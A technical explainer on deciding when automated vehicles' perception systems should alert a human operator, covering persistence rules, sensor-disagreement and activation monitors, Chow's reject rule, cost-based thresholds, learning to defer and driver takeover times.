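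With an alert threshold of 0.7, a rule that judges each frame separately raises an alert for the flickering box in frames 2, 5 and 7. A persistence rule that requires three consecutive frames above the threshold doesn't raise an alert for that box, and neither does a rule that uses the smoothed value. Both still alert the operator to the steadily doubtful box, the persistence rule in frame 4 and the smoothing rule in frame 5. At ten frames a second, these alerts come 0.2 and 0.3 seconds later than the single-frame rule's.

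The flickering box deserved an alert if it was a pedestrian whom the detector recognised only some of the time, but not if it was a reflection in a shop window. A looser persistence rule, requiring any three of the last six frames, would raise an alert in frame 7.

Persistence rules can reduce false alarms, but by less than a calculation that assumes independent frames would suggest. If 1 percent of frames exceed the threshold by chance, a single-frame rule triggers 360 times an hour at ten frames a second. If the frames were independent, a rule requiring three in a row would trigger about once in 28 hours. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever confused the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next.

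Many alarm systems also use separate levels for raising and clearing an alert. If the uncertainty goes 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69, 0.73, a single level of 0.7 produces three alerts in half a second. If the alert starts above 0.7 but ends only below 0.5, the operator gets one alert.

All of these rules need a tracker, software that matches boxes that show the same object from one frame to the next. Without one, the system can only follow the highest value in each frame, so three different boxes that each flicker once could together satisfy the persistence rule.

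### Would an answer change what the machine does?

A car may be unsure whether an object on the far pavement is a bin or a postbox, but it will drive past in the same way, so calling an operator would waste their attention. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose calling for help only if the answer could improve the car's plan. Their system calls a large AI model on a remote server, but a car could use the same test to decide when to call an operator.

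The system first looks for boxes with a confidence below 0.8, which may show unknown objects. It then plans a route with every obstacle enlarged to allow for uncertainty about its position. The cost of this cautious plan, J₀, increases with detours and abrupt control inputs. Next, the system samples plausible positions for the obstacles, makes a new plan for each sample and averages the relative savings:

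expected gain = average of (J₀ − Jᵢ) / J₀

Here Jᵢ is the cost of the plan for sample i. Suppose the cautious plan has a cost of 100 because the car has to swerve. In three of five samples, the car has room to drive straight on, at a cost of 60, and in the other two the cost is still 100. The expected gain is 3 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.24. For the object on the far pavement, the plan for every sample has the same cost as the cautious plan, so the gain is 0 however uncertain the object's position is.

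The system subtracts a penalty for the call and the expected delay. It sends a request only if the result exceeds a limit and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. The onboard planner keeps control throughout and ignores answers that arrive too late.

In a driving simulator, Chen and colleagues tested the system on a 110-metre route with four objects the detector had not learned. The system made two calls and finished in 22.4 seconds on average. A system that called every 5 seconds made four calls and took 24.1 seconds, and a car without help took 25.9 seconds. In another test with two unknown objects, the system's success rate was more than 6 percent higher than the next best system's. With only one unknown object, the car that called at fixed intervals finished slightly sooner.

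This method offers limited protection because its confidence screen caught only 61 percent of the unknown objects in test images, and it does not examine high-confidence mistakes further. The expected gain measures how much an answer could improve a cautious plan, not how dangerous the current plan is. The samples only move obstacles that already have boxes, so an object the detector missed adds nothing to the expected gain.

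### Checking the planned path

A system can also check the plan without using the detector's uncertainty. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for delivery robots that drive on pavements with help from a remote operator. It draws the robot's predicted path on the camera image, as wide as the robot. A separate network marks every pixel that belongs to something impassable, such as a wall. If more than 10 percent of the path's pixels are marked, a person should take over.

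Because this network labels pixels, it can react to an obstacle that never received a box. But the 10 percent rule is based on area rather than danger. If the path covers 20,000 pixels, a wall that overlaps 2,500 of them triggers a takeover, while a bollard in the middle of the path that covers 800 does not.

*AURA*'s other trigger is a broken instruction. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, receives one picture showing the predicted path and another showing the path a human operator took. It answers yes or no to whether a person should take over, for example because the robot has chosen the wrong branch of a path. This version works only on recorded drives because it needs the human's path for comparison.

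Ma and colleagues used the two triggers to compare navigation systems on 29 recorded scenarios, assuming that each takeover lasts 2 seconds. Their robot was under human control 22.4 percent of the time, compared with 41.6 and 54.5 percent for two earlier systems. When the person gave a short text instruction instead of steering, this fell to 12.5 percent. That is a cut of more than 44 percent in the time under human control, though they describe it as a cut in the frequency of takeovers, which actually rose from 0.116 to 0.170 a second.

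These results show how often the triggers fired, not whether they should have, so a low figure could also mean they missed dangers. In a trial on 2.8 kilometres of real pavement, the robot was under human control only 1.7 percent of the time. Human supervisors made those interventions, so the trial provides little evidence about the automatic triggers.

### When sensors disagree

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, identify five ways a component inside a detector can fail and leave an object undetected. They found that the mix of these failures differs significantly between benchmark photographs and robots in use. In each case, the object has no box, so every rule for combining boxes leaves it out.

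A second sensor may have detected the object, though. If the lidar detector reports something in the road and the camera detector does not, one of them is wrong, and the system can raise an alert without knowing which. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often this could work. They ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, and checked which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column is calculated from their figures.

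| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Share of lidar's misses that the camera found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 67% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 36% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 18% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 6% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 22% |

Disagreement between the camera and lidar detectors works well for revealing missed objects close to the car. Within 10 metres, the camera found two thirds of the objects that the lidar detector missed. Further away, where an alert would leave more time to react, the two detectors increasingly miss the same objects, so they agree as they would on an empty road. Misses also vary by type of object: the two detectors together missed 46 percent of bicycles and 23 percent of cars.

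These shares depend on the detectors, and Cao and colleagues found that stronger detectors jointly miss fewer objects. Their study also covers only real objects. A box from a single sensor may mark something that isn't there, so alerting the operator to every disagreement could cause false alarms, which the study doesn't measure.

### When an object vanishes

A parked lorry 30 metres ahead cannot disappear in a tenth of a second. If the detector boxed it in the previous ten frames but not in this one, either something is blocking the view or the detector has missed it. Trackers therefore keep an object in memory for a while after its last detection.

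In an example used by Salvi and colleagues, a car approaches a stopped one, and the tracker drops the stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. At their assumed ten frames a second, only 0.5 seconds remain when the tracker drops the stopped car, which is far too late to call a person. Alerting after three consecutive misses would leave 1.1 seconds, but that is still very little time, and many harmless gaps in detection would also trigger alerts.

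Tracking cannot help if the detector never finds the object at all, as may happen with an overturned lorry.

### Monitors inside the detector

A network's internal features, or activations, can contain traces of an object missing from its final output. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) builds on the observation that when a detector misses a traffic sign, some regions of its feature maps usually still respond to the sign. The paper trains a second classifier to examine the regions that responded but received no box.

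Later monitors assess the whole frame. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) uses a detector's internal features to estimate its mAP over a series of frames. In some of the paper's examples, mAP was below 0.4 while the detector's confidence stayed above 0.5.

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) average the activations at four depths of a camera detector and train a small network to predict whether the detector missed at least one object in the image. They compare this network with a monitor that uses only the detector's confidence scores and one that uses only the last of the four layers. The table gives the AUROC for separating images with a missed object from images without one.

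| Detector and test images | Confidence scores | Last layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

The activations helped on KITTI, but on BDD100K, which covers more varied weather and lighting, the improvement over the confidence scores was 0.015 or less. The monitor also treats a missed car far away the same as a missed pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle. It could score well partly by recognising crowded scenes, where a detector nearly always misses something.

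Yatbaz and colleagues count only misses in the corridor ahead, which is a harder and more useful task. Their monitor summarises the activations of CenterPoint, a lidar detector, over four frames covering 1.5 seconds. It reached an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.686 for the same monitor with a single frame. On average, about 152 of every 1,000 test frames contain a miss. At a threshold that catches half of the misses, the monitor correctly flags 76 frames and wrongly flags 203 of the other 848. At a threshold that catches 95 percent, it correctly flags 144 and wrongly flags 644, so it flags most of the drive.

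They also tried using the detector's confidence, treating a frame as doubtful if even its most confident box had a low score. The AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance, and averaging over four frames lowered it to 0.423. A high score for one object isn't evidence that the detector found the others. They suggest the result was worse than chance probably because frames with a miss contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one with a very high score.

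The monitor predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones (0.687 against 0.692, in a slightly different version). Many misses last for several frames, so it may mostly be recognising failures that have already begun rather than giving useful warning. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor to supplement other evidence, not as an alarm on its own.

Other monitors judge only the driving conditions and image quality, not the detector's activations. Salvi and colleagues trained several to predict misses from the weather, time of day, road type, and the image's brightness, contrast and blur. For missed cars directly ahead, a neural network caught about 85 percent but raised needless alerts in 77 percent of the images. A simpler statistical classifier did no better than random guessing. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor raised needless alerts in only 3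 percent of images, but it caught none of the missed cars directly ahead. The test contained only about a dozen of these misses, so the exact percentages mean little.

### Blinded and degraded sensors

A detector can miss objects because the sensor fails to capture them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how mud or insects on the protective window create blind spots, strong sunlight saturates the sensor, and water that leaks into the housing can cause total failure. If mud covers a camera, the detector may produce no boxes, which leaves no uncertainty scores to trigger an alert.

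A sensor monitor checks directly for sensor faults, regardless of what is in the scene. *VALISENS* (2025) includes one for cameras, which recognises dirt, ice, fogging, bad weather and permanent defects in the image sensor. In the same project, the mAP of a YOLO-based detector fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened in two steps. *VALISENS* suggests warning the driver, requesting a cleaning or switching to other sensors. Tesla's cars also have a system that detects degraded camera visibility, and a later section covers its record.

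An alert about a dirty lens is most useful before the detector starts to fail. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) presents a monitor that gives each image a health score, and measures how long before a YOLOv8 detector's failure the score raises a warning, separately for each kind of degradation. The monitor was trained on KITTI images with twelve kinds of artificial damage, because real driving data rarely have labels for how degraded an image is. It also transferred to real images of fog, rain and snow.

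A sensor monitor does not help when the camera is clean but the object is unfamiliar, so a system needs several monitors. Combining them raises the same problem as combining boxes. If four monitors each wrongly flag 5 percent of frames, independently, a system that alerts when any of them triggers would wrongly alert on 18.5 percent of frames. Requiring at least two to agree reduces this to 1.4 percent, but the system then ignores any failure that only one monitor can detect, such as a pedestrian whom only the lidar has found.

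## How uncertain is too uncertain?

The alert rules in the previous section all compare a score with a threshold, but the example thresholds, such as 0.7, were arbitrary. Choosing one means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed alert. The basic method comes from the 1950s, when engineers were designing machines to read printed characters.

### Chow's reject rule

A character reader can either classify a smudged digit anyway or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow (1957) treated this choice as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a loss to each outcome (an error, a rejection or a correct reading), then looks for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

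Suppose a correct reading has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. If the machine's best guess has a probability w of being right, the expected loss is 1 − w for guessing and c for rejecting. The machine should therefore reject when 1 − w is greater than c. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule as a threshold on w, whose best value depends on the relative losses of error and rejection.

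*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. It only has to determine where the probability lies relative to these two thresholds, so it doesn't have to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96.

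The rule is useful only if c, the penalty for rejecting a prediction, is fairly low. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that c should be below 0.5 on this scale, since a random guess between two answers has an average penalty of 0.5.

### From rejecting a digit to alerting an operator

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to every rejection. An operator who receives an alert may fail to prevent the harm, so the calculation also needs r, the probability that the operator succeeds. Let p be the probability of a perception failure that matters, C_harm the cost of the harm, and C_false the cost of a false alarm.

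Without an alert, the expected cost is p × C_harm. With an alert, it is p × (1 − r) × C_harm for the harm that the person fails to prevent, plus (1 − p) × C_false for the chance that nothing was wrong. The alert is the cheaper option when:

p > C_false / (r × C_harm + C_false)

If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and the person always prevents it (r = 1), the system should alert when p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. If the person succeeds only half the time (r = 0.5), the threshold rises to 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. Taylor and colleagues use the r = 1 rule to set a detector's confidence cut-off.

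These thresholds are far below the 20 percent chance of a wrong box in the earlier example. However, p is usually much smaller than the chance that some box in the frame is wrong, because most perception errors lie outside the car's path, as in Salvi and colleagues' street images.

A higher threshold for a less able person doesn't mean that the situation has become safer. If p is 1 percent and r is 0.5, the alert halves the expected harm from 10 false alarms' worth to 5, and the remaining 5 is a reason for the machine to do something itself. Suppose the machine can also stop. Stopping prevents 95 percent of the harm, and an unnecessary stop costs as much as 20 false alarms. The cheapest action then depends on both p and r:

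| Chance that the person prevents the harm (r) | Drive on if p is below | Alert the person if p is between | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 0.11% and 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.20% and 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.99% | 0.99% and 2.2% | 2.2% |

As r falls, the range in which an alert is the best choice shrinks from both ends. When r is below about 0.05, an alert is never the best choice, and the machine should either drive on or stop.

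An unnecessary stop may be trivial for a delivery robot on a pavement but dangerous for a lorry on a motorway, where the vehicle behind might hit it. A system can also combine actions. For example, a car that slows down while it alerts the driver gives the driver more time to respond, which raises r.

### Most alerts are false when failures are rare

Suppose a monitor divides driving into ten-second windows, and one window in 10,000 contains a critical perception failure, or about one failure every 28 hours. The monitor detects 95 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other windows.

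A million windows contain 100 failures, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 windows, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.94 percent, are real. An hour has 360 windows, so the operator gets about 3.6 false alarms an hour and one real alert every 29 hours.

Catching all 100 failures would raise the share of real alerts only to 0.99 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 8.7 percent. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one window in 10,500.

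A laboratory test can hide the problem when failures are more common in the test than in use. If half the test windows contained a failure, 99 percent of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in the laboratory and on the road, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are. Predicting what share of an operator's alerts will be correct also requires the failure rate in use.

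### Choosing the threshold by counting costs

The monitor is worth having by the cost formula, although an operator might conclude from these numbers that it is useless. With a cost ratio of 1,000 and r = 1, an alert is justified if it has more than a 0.1 percent chance of being real, and the average alert here has a 0.94 percent chance.

But the average isn't enough to choose a threshold, because a stricter setting might be even better. One way to find out is to try several settings on labelled data and add up the costs. The table does this for four settings of an invented monitor, where B is the setting just described. Costs are totals over 10,000 windows, measured in false alarms. Without any alerts, the cost is 1,000, from one missed failure.

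| Setting | Failures caught | False alarms an hour | Cost if r = 1 | Cost if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 18 | 510 | 1,005 |
| B | 95% | 3.6 | 150 | 625 |
| C | 80% | 0.36 | 210 | 610 |
| D | 60% | 0.036 | 401 | 701 |

If the person always prevents the harm, B is best. If the person succeeds half the time, C is slightly better than B, and A is worse than having no alerts. The table uses the same r at every setting. If frequent false alarms make people respond more slowly or less often, r will be lower at A and B than at C and D, which favours the stricter settings.

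Unlike the formula, this method works with uncalibrated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a monitor's estimates are correct for cars but half the correct value for pedestrians, a 0.2 percent threshold for cars corresponds to a 0.1 percent threshold for pedestrians.

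Such low probabilities are hard to estimate accurately. To check an estimated p of 0.1 percent, engineers might collect 10,000 windows with that estimate. They would expect about 10 failures, give or take 3, so they could not reliably tell a true rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.13 percent.

Hendrickx and colleagues therefore recommend a method that Tortorella published in 2000. It uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of failures caught against the share of other windows flagged at every threshold. The best threshold is where the curve touches the lowest-cost line, whose slope depends on the costs and the failure rate. With true probabilities, the method gives the same result as Chow's rule. The table is a version of this method with only four points.

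Hendrickx and colleagues also discuss using several local thresholds instead of a global one, for example where mistakes on some classes are more serious. In driving, the threshold could vary with speed. If harm is as bad as 1,000 false alarms on a fast road but only 20 in a car park at walking pace, the thresholds for r = 1 are 0.1 percent and 4.8 percent. However, each additional threshold needs its own data, and failures are already scarce.

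### Fixing the false alarms or the missed alerts instead

Engineers can avoid putting a number on how bad each kind of error is by holding the rate of one kind at a set level and minimising the rate of the other. Chow's 1957 paper considered this approach, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate.

A false-alarm budget sets the number of false alarms per hour. If a monitor checks 360 windows an hour and the budget is one false alarm, engineers run the monitor on windows without failures and choose the threshold that 1 in 360 of them exceeds. They don't need examples of failures, and they can relate the budget to the operator's workload. At one false alarm per car per hour, an assistant responsible for 43 cars, as at Waymo, would get one about every 84 seconds.

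A false-alarm budget doesn't measure how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that outputs random numbers can meet a budget of one false alarm an hour as easily as a good monitor can. A single budget for the whole fleet also treats an alert outside a school the same as one on an empty road.

Engineers can instead choose the threshold by limiting missed alerts. If they have recordings of 40 failures and want to catch 95 percent, they choose the highest threshold that still flags 38 of them and accept the resulting number of false alarms. That number can be impractical. In Yatbaz and colleagues' lidar tests, catching 95 percent of the misses meant flagging most of the drive. Collecting the recordings is also slow, since at one failure every 28 hours, 40 failures take about 1,100 hours of driving. A later section covers how much a limit based on so few examples can guarantee.

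*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a compromise for classifiers. It sets two limits on rejection rates instead of one and uses the ROC curve to avoid relying on exact probabilities or known costs.

### What one false alarm an hour buys

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, tested a false-alarm budget on recordings they collected of ordinary driving in cars with Level 2 assistance. The recordings combine video of the road and the driver with speed, steering and pedal signals, radar and route information. The first release, in April 2026, had 129 hours, and the current version has 204.9 hours from 173 drivers in 108 car models.

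The tests use a fixed 162.1-hour part of the collection, in which drivers switched the assistance on 1,800 times and took back control 1,793 times. A model receives five seconds of data and predicts whether the driver will switch within the next three seconds. Wang and colleagues tested the models on drivers who were not in the training data.

The study splits takeover prediction into two tasks because drivers usually take back control by braking, accelerating or steering. In the detection task, the model receives those inputs, so it may simply recognise a takeover that has already begun. In the anticipation task, the model gets no data on the pedals or the force on the steering wheel, and the five-second input window ends at least one second before the driver acts.

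The table gives the best result for each task. Random guessing would give an average precision equal to the share of windows that precede a switch.

| Task | Share of windows before a switch | Average precision | Caught at one false alarm an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver will switch assistance on | 0.148 | 0.335 | 7% |
| Takeover, driver's inputs visible | 0.120 | 0.514 | 28% |
| Takeover, driver's inputs hidden | 0.035 | 0.070 | 2% |

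A low base rate doesn't explain these poor results. The 16 hours of test driving for the detection task contained 217 takeovers, about 13 an hour, compared with one failure in 28 hours in the example above. Limited to one false alarm an hour, the best detection model caught about 61 of the 217 takeovers and raised 16 false alarms, so most of its alerts were real. In the anticipation task, the best model caught 2 of 92 takeovers.

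Allowing more false alarms helped only a little. One detection model caught 26.7 percent of takeovers at half a false alarm an hour and 29.5 percent at two an hour, so it caught about 6 more takeovers but raised about 24 more false alarms.

A detection model's average precision, counted per event, was 0.72 when the driver took over steering alone but 0.05 when the driver took over both steering and speed, which are the takeovers that matter most.

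Wang and colleagues tried longer recordings, larger models and other training methods on the anticipation task, and none did much better than chance. They suspect that the recordings lack the necessary information, and suggest measuring the driver's gaze or physiological state.

*BATON* provides little evidence about how well a perception monitor could perform, because it predicts what drivers do. Drivers take over to leave a motorway or out of habit, as well as because the car has made a perception error. The inputs also don't include the object detector's uncertainty. The study shows that average precision can make a model look much better than it is. A model that scored 0.514, more than four times chance, missed 72 percent of events at a false alarm rate that a driver might tolerate.

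### Two thresholds with human review between them

A single threshold separates the cases the machine handles from those a person checks. When there are two possible answers, the machine can use two thresholds, deciding the clear cases on either side itself and sending only those in between to a person. Chow's rule takes this form in the example with c = 0.2.

*Moving object detection from multi-depth images with an attention-enhanced CNN* (Shibukawa, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for faint bodies beyond Neptune that uses two thresholds. Software combines many telescope images into about 2,000 candidate pictures a night, and people used to inspect every one. A neural network now scores each picture from 0 to 1 for the presence of a real object.

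The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds on 3,015 pictures from a night that was not in the network's training data, and chose 0.41 and 0.25. The network accepts a picture as a real object if it scores above 0.41 and dismisses it as noise if it scores below 0.25. A person looks at the rest, which made up only 0.63 percent of the pictures, or about 19.

The error rate was 0.08 percent for the pictures accepted as objects and 5 percent for those dismissed as noise. Since 372 of the pictures contained no object, the 5 percent rate implies that the network dismissed roughly 20 of the 2,643 real objects without human review. A survey that counts bodies can correct for a small loss like this, but a team looking for the one object that a spacecraft could observe may not be able to accept that risk.

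These results are probably optimistic, because Shibukawa and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure the errors. Another night with different weather could need different thresholds. Nobody sees the pictures outside the band, so the team would notice a change only if someone checked a random sample of them.

The method suits astronomy because a person can review an uncertain image the next morning. In a moving car, the middle band is useful only if the car can do something safe, such as slowing down, while the person decides.

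### Learning to defer

All of these methods are based on how likely the machine is to be wrong, but an alert helps only if the person is likely to do better. The formula for p accounts for this through r, but r is the same in every situation, even though a remote assistant can help far more with an overturned lorry in clear weather than with a shape in thick fog.

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that estimates this difference case by case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, trace it back to Chow's work. They argue that a constant cost of rejection leaves out the quality of the expert who takes over. One of the costs they suggest is:

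cost of deferring = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

Here β is the penalty for asking the assistant and α the penalty for a wrong answer from the assistant. Suppose α = 1, β = 0.05, and the detector has a 40 percent chance of being wrong about both the foggy scene and the lorry. If the assistant also has a 40 percent chance of being wrong in fog, the expected penalty is 0.45 for deferring and 0.40 for keeping the detector's answer. If the assistant has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong about the lorry, the expected penalty for deferring is 0.06. Chow's rule would treat the two scenes alike, because the detector is equally uncertain about them.

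With several experts, each has its own penalty, and the system picks the option with the lowest penalty. In a car, the experts might be the driver, a remote assistant and a larger AI model on a server.

Most methods compute a score for how much more likely the person is to be right than the machine, and defer to the person when the score exceeds a threshold. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2025) describes two ways to set this threshold. One picks the value that gives the machine and the person together the highest accuracy on held-out data. The other fixes the share of cases that the machine should handle. If that share is 95 percent, the threshold is the score that 95 percent of the held-out cases fall below.

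Palomba and colleagues focus mainly on how to tell whether deferring to a person helped. High accuracy for the combined system doesn't prove it, because the machine might have been right about the same cases. The comparison is easy if the machine's own answers to the deferred cases are on record. For example, if people were right in 80 of 100 deferred cases and the machine would have been right in 70, deferring gained 10 correct answers.

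Often there is no record of what the system would have done alone, for example after a driver has braked. Palomba and colleagues then compare cases just above the alert threshold with cases just below it, which should be nearly alike except that a person handled the first group. This measures the benefit of human handling only near the threshold, and it requires that nothing else changes abruptly there. If the car also slows down whenever it alerts the driver, the measured benefit would include the effect of the lower speed.

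The main obstacle to using learning to defer for perception alerts is a lack of data. The method needs examples of how people perform in situations where the detector fails, and both the failures and the recorded human responses are rare. An assistant may also do worse with a few seconds to act than when answering a question about a still image in a test. Engineers can still use the idea without a trained model by setting r by hand, with a lower value for fog than for clear weather.

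### Can anyone agree on the costs?

It is hard to set an alert threshold by weighing false alarms against missed alerts, because nobody can say how many false alarms are as bad as a death. The two errors also affect different parties, since a company pays for the assistants who answer false alarms, while a pedestrian may be harmed by a missed alert.

A common argument is that any rejection threshold implies a judgment about how bad a rejection is relative to an error, even if nobody has stated it. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes a result that Chow published in 1970: on the curve of errors against rejections, the downward slope at any point equals the rejection threshold there. With a threshold of 0.2, five more rejections prevent about one more error, so whoever chose that threshold has in effect judged that preventing one error is worth about five rejections.

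The same holds for the four settings in the earlier table. Moving from C to B adds 90 false alarms per 10,000 windows and catches 0.15 more failures, or one for every 600 false alarms. A team that picks C has therefore decided that catching a failure isn't worth 600 false alarms. If the operator prevents the harm in only half of the failures caught, the team has judged the harm to be less bad than 1,200 false alarms.

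Working backwards from a threshold can expose a bad choice. Rearranging the alert formula shows that a threshold of p implies the harm is (1 − p)/(r × p) times as bad as a false alarm. If the threshold is 20 percent and r is 1, the harm is only 4 times as bad, which few people would defend for a collision.

The calculation is valid only if p is the probability of a failure that matters. If p is set to a box's uncertainty instead, a threshold of 0.7 with r = 0.5 would imply that a collision is slightly less bad than a false alarm. But if only one wrong box in 500 leads to a failure that matters, an uncertainty of 0.7 means a p of about 0.14 percent, which implies that a collision is about 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm. Inferring the costs from a threshold therefore requires estimates of p and r, which may be as contentious as the costs.

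People also don't need to agree on an exact ratio. If r is 1, B is the best of the four settings for every ratio between 600 and 10,000. A regulator who puts the ratio at 8,000 and a manufacturer who puts it at 800 would both choose B. If the manufacturer put it at 400 instead, the manufacturer would choose C.

If people still disagree about the threshold, the system can at least record which one it used. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, does this for a model that answers "yes", "no" or "to be decided" to questions about text. The paper doesn't estimate the consequences of errors, but leaves the thresholds to whoever deploys the model, and the system logs the threshold in force with every decision. After a crash, an investigator could use such a log from a car to work out how many false alarms the fleet operator had been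 willing to accept to prevent it.

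## How much time does a person need, and what do false alarms do to them?

In the cost formula for alerts, r is the probability that the person prevents the harm. It depends on how much time is left when the alert starts and on whether the person still takes alerts seriously.

### A budget of four seconds

Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and its camera first sees an obstacle 100 metres ahead. At constant speed, the car reaches it in 4 seconds. The system needs some of that time to detect the problem and alert the driver, the driver needs some to look, understand and act, and the car needs the rest to brake.

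If the system runs at ten frames a second and alerts after three doubtful frames in a row, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. Processing that frame and starting the signal might take another 0.3 seconds. On a dry road, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop from this speed, so braking has to begin within 2.2 seconds of the first detection. This leaves the person a lead time of 1.7 seconds. Swerving can start slightly later, because moving 2 metres sideways takes about 1.4 seconds at 4 m/s², but it only works if the next lane is free.

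The average takeover time in the largest meta-analysis described below is 2.72 seconds. A driver who takes that long starts to brake 20 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 68 km/h.

Changing the alert threshold hardly helps. If the system alerted on the first frame, the driver would gain 0.2 seconds and the impact speed would fall to about 60 km/h. No threshold can do better, because the camera had no earlier evidence of the obstacle.

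Detecting obstacles from further away, driving more slowly and letting the car act first all help. To give the driver 7 seconds, the camera has to detect the obstacle at 232 metres, or a car with a 100-metre range has to stay below about 12 m/s (43 km/h). The car can also brake gently while it alerts the driver. Braking at only 2 m/s² during the driver's 2.72 seconds reduces the impact speed from 68 km/h to about 9 km/h.

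A threshold can still give the operator more time if it applies to something other than the obstacle. Fog, a dirty lens or a general rise in uncertainty may be measurable well before anything appears in the road.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

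The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they were presumably in no hurry. Takeover time therefore reflects how quickly drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with low urgency.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. The rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

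| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver holds a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic is present* | +0.49 s |
| Driver does a visual task, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Car issues a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

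Holding a phone slows a driver's response far more than watching a film on a fixed screen. A signal that the driver can hear or feel saves almost as much time as the whole lead time in the 100-metre example. Where the driver feels the signal may matter too. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), another meta-analysis, found that drivers often responded faster to vibration at the hands than in the seat, though this depended on the context.

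Averages are a poor basis for a safety margin, because a few people take much longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the meta-analysis, that collisions come from these outliers. In one urgent scenario in light traffic, drivers talking on the phone took an average of 2.32 seconds to respond to a sound, with a standard deviation of 1.29 seconds. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times, only 37 percent of those drivers would respond within 1.7 seconds, and one in twenty would take longer than 4.8 seconds. In the 100-metre example, r could then be no higher than 0.37.

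Nearly all of the 129 experiments used simulators, and only five used real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites 1,143 takeovers by test drivers, recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, as a sign that simulators and real cars give different results. Those takeovers took 1.14 seconds on average, but the drivers' job was to watch the road, so the average is of little use for estimating how long someone reading a book would need.

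### How much time is enough?

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. A time budget is the time between the request for the driver to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit, such as an obstacle. Researchers have most often used 7 seconds for distracted drivers, although some of them found that drivers understood the situation poorly with that budget.

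The recommended time budgets may be too short. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but it can't show whether people need more than 7.

Liang and colleagues propose replacing fixed budgets with a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

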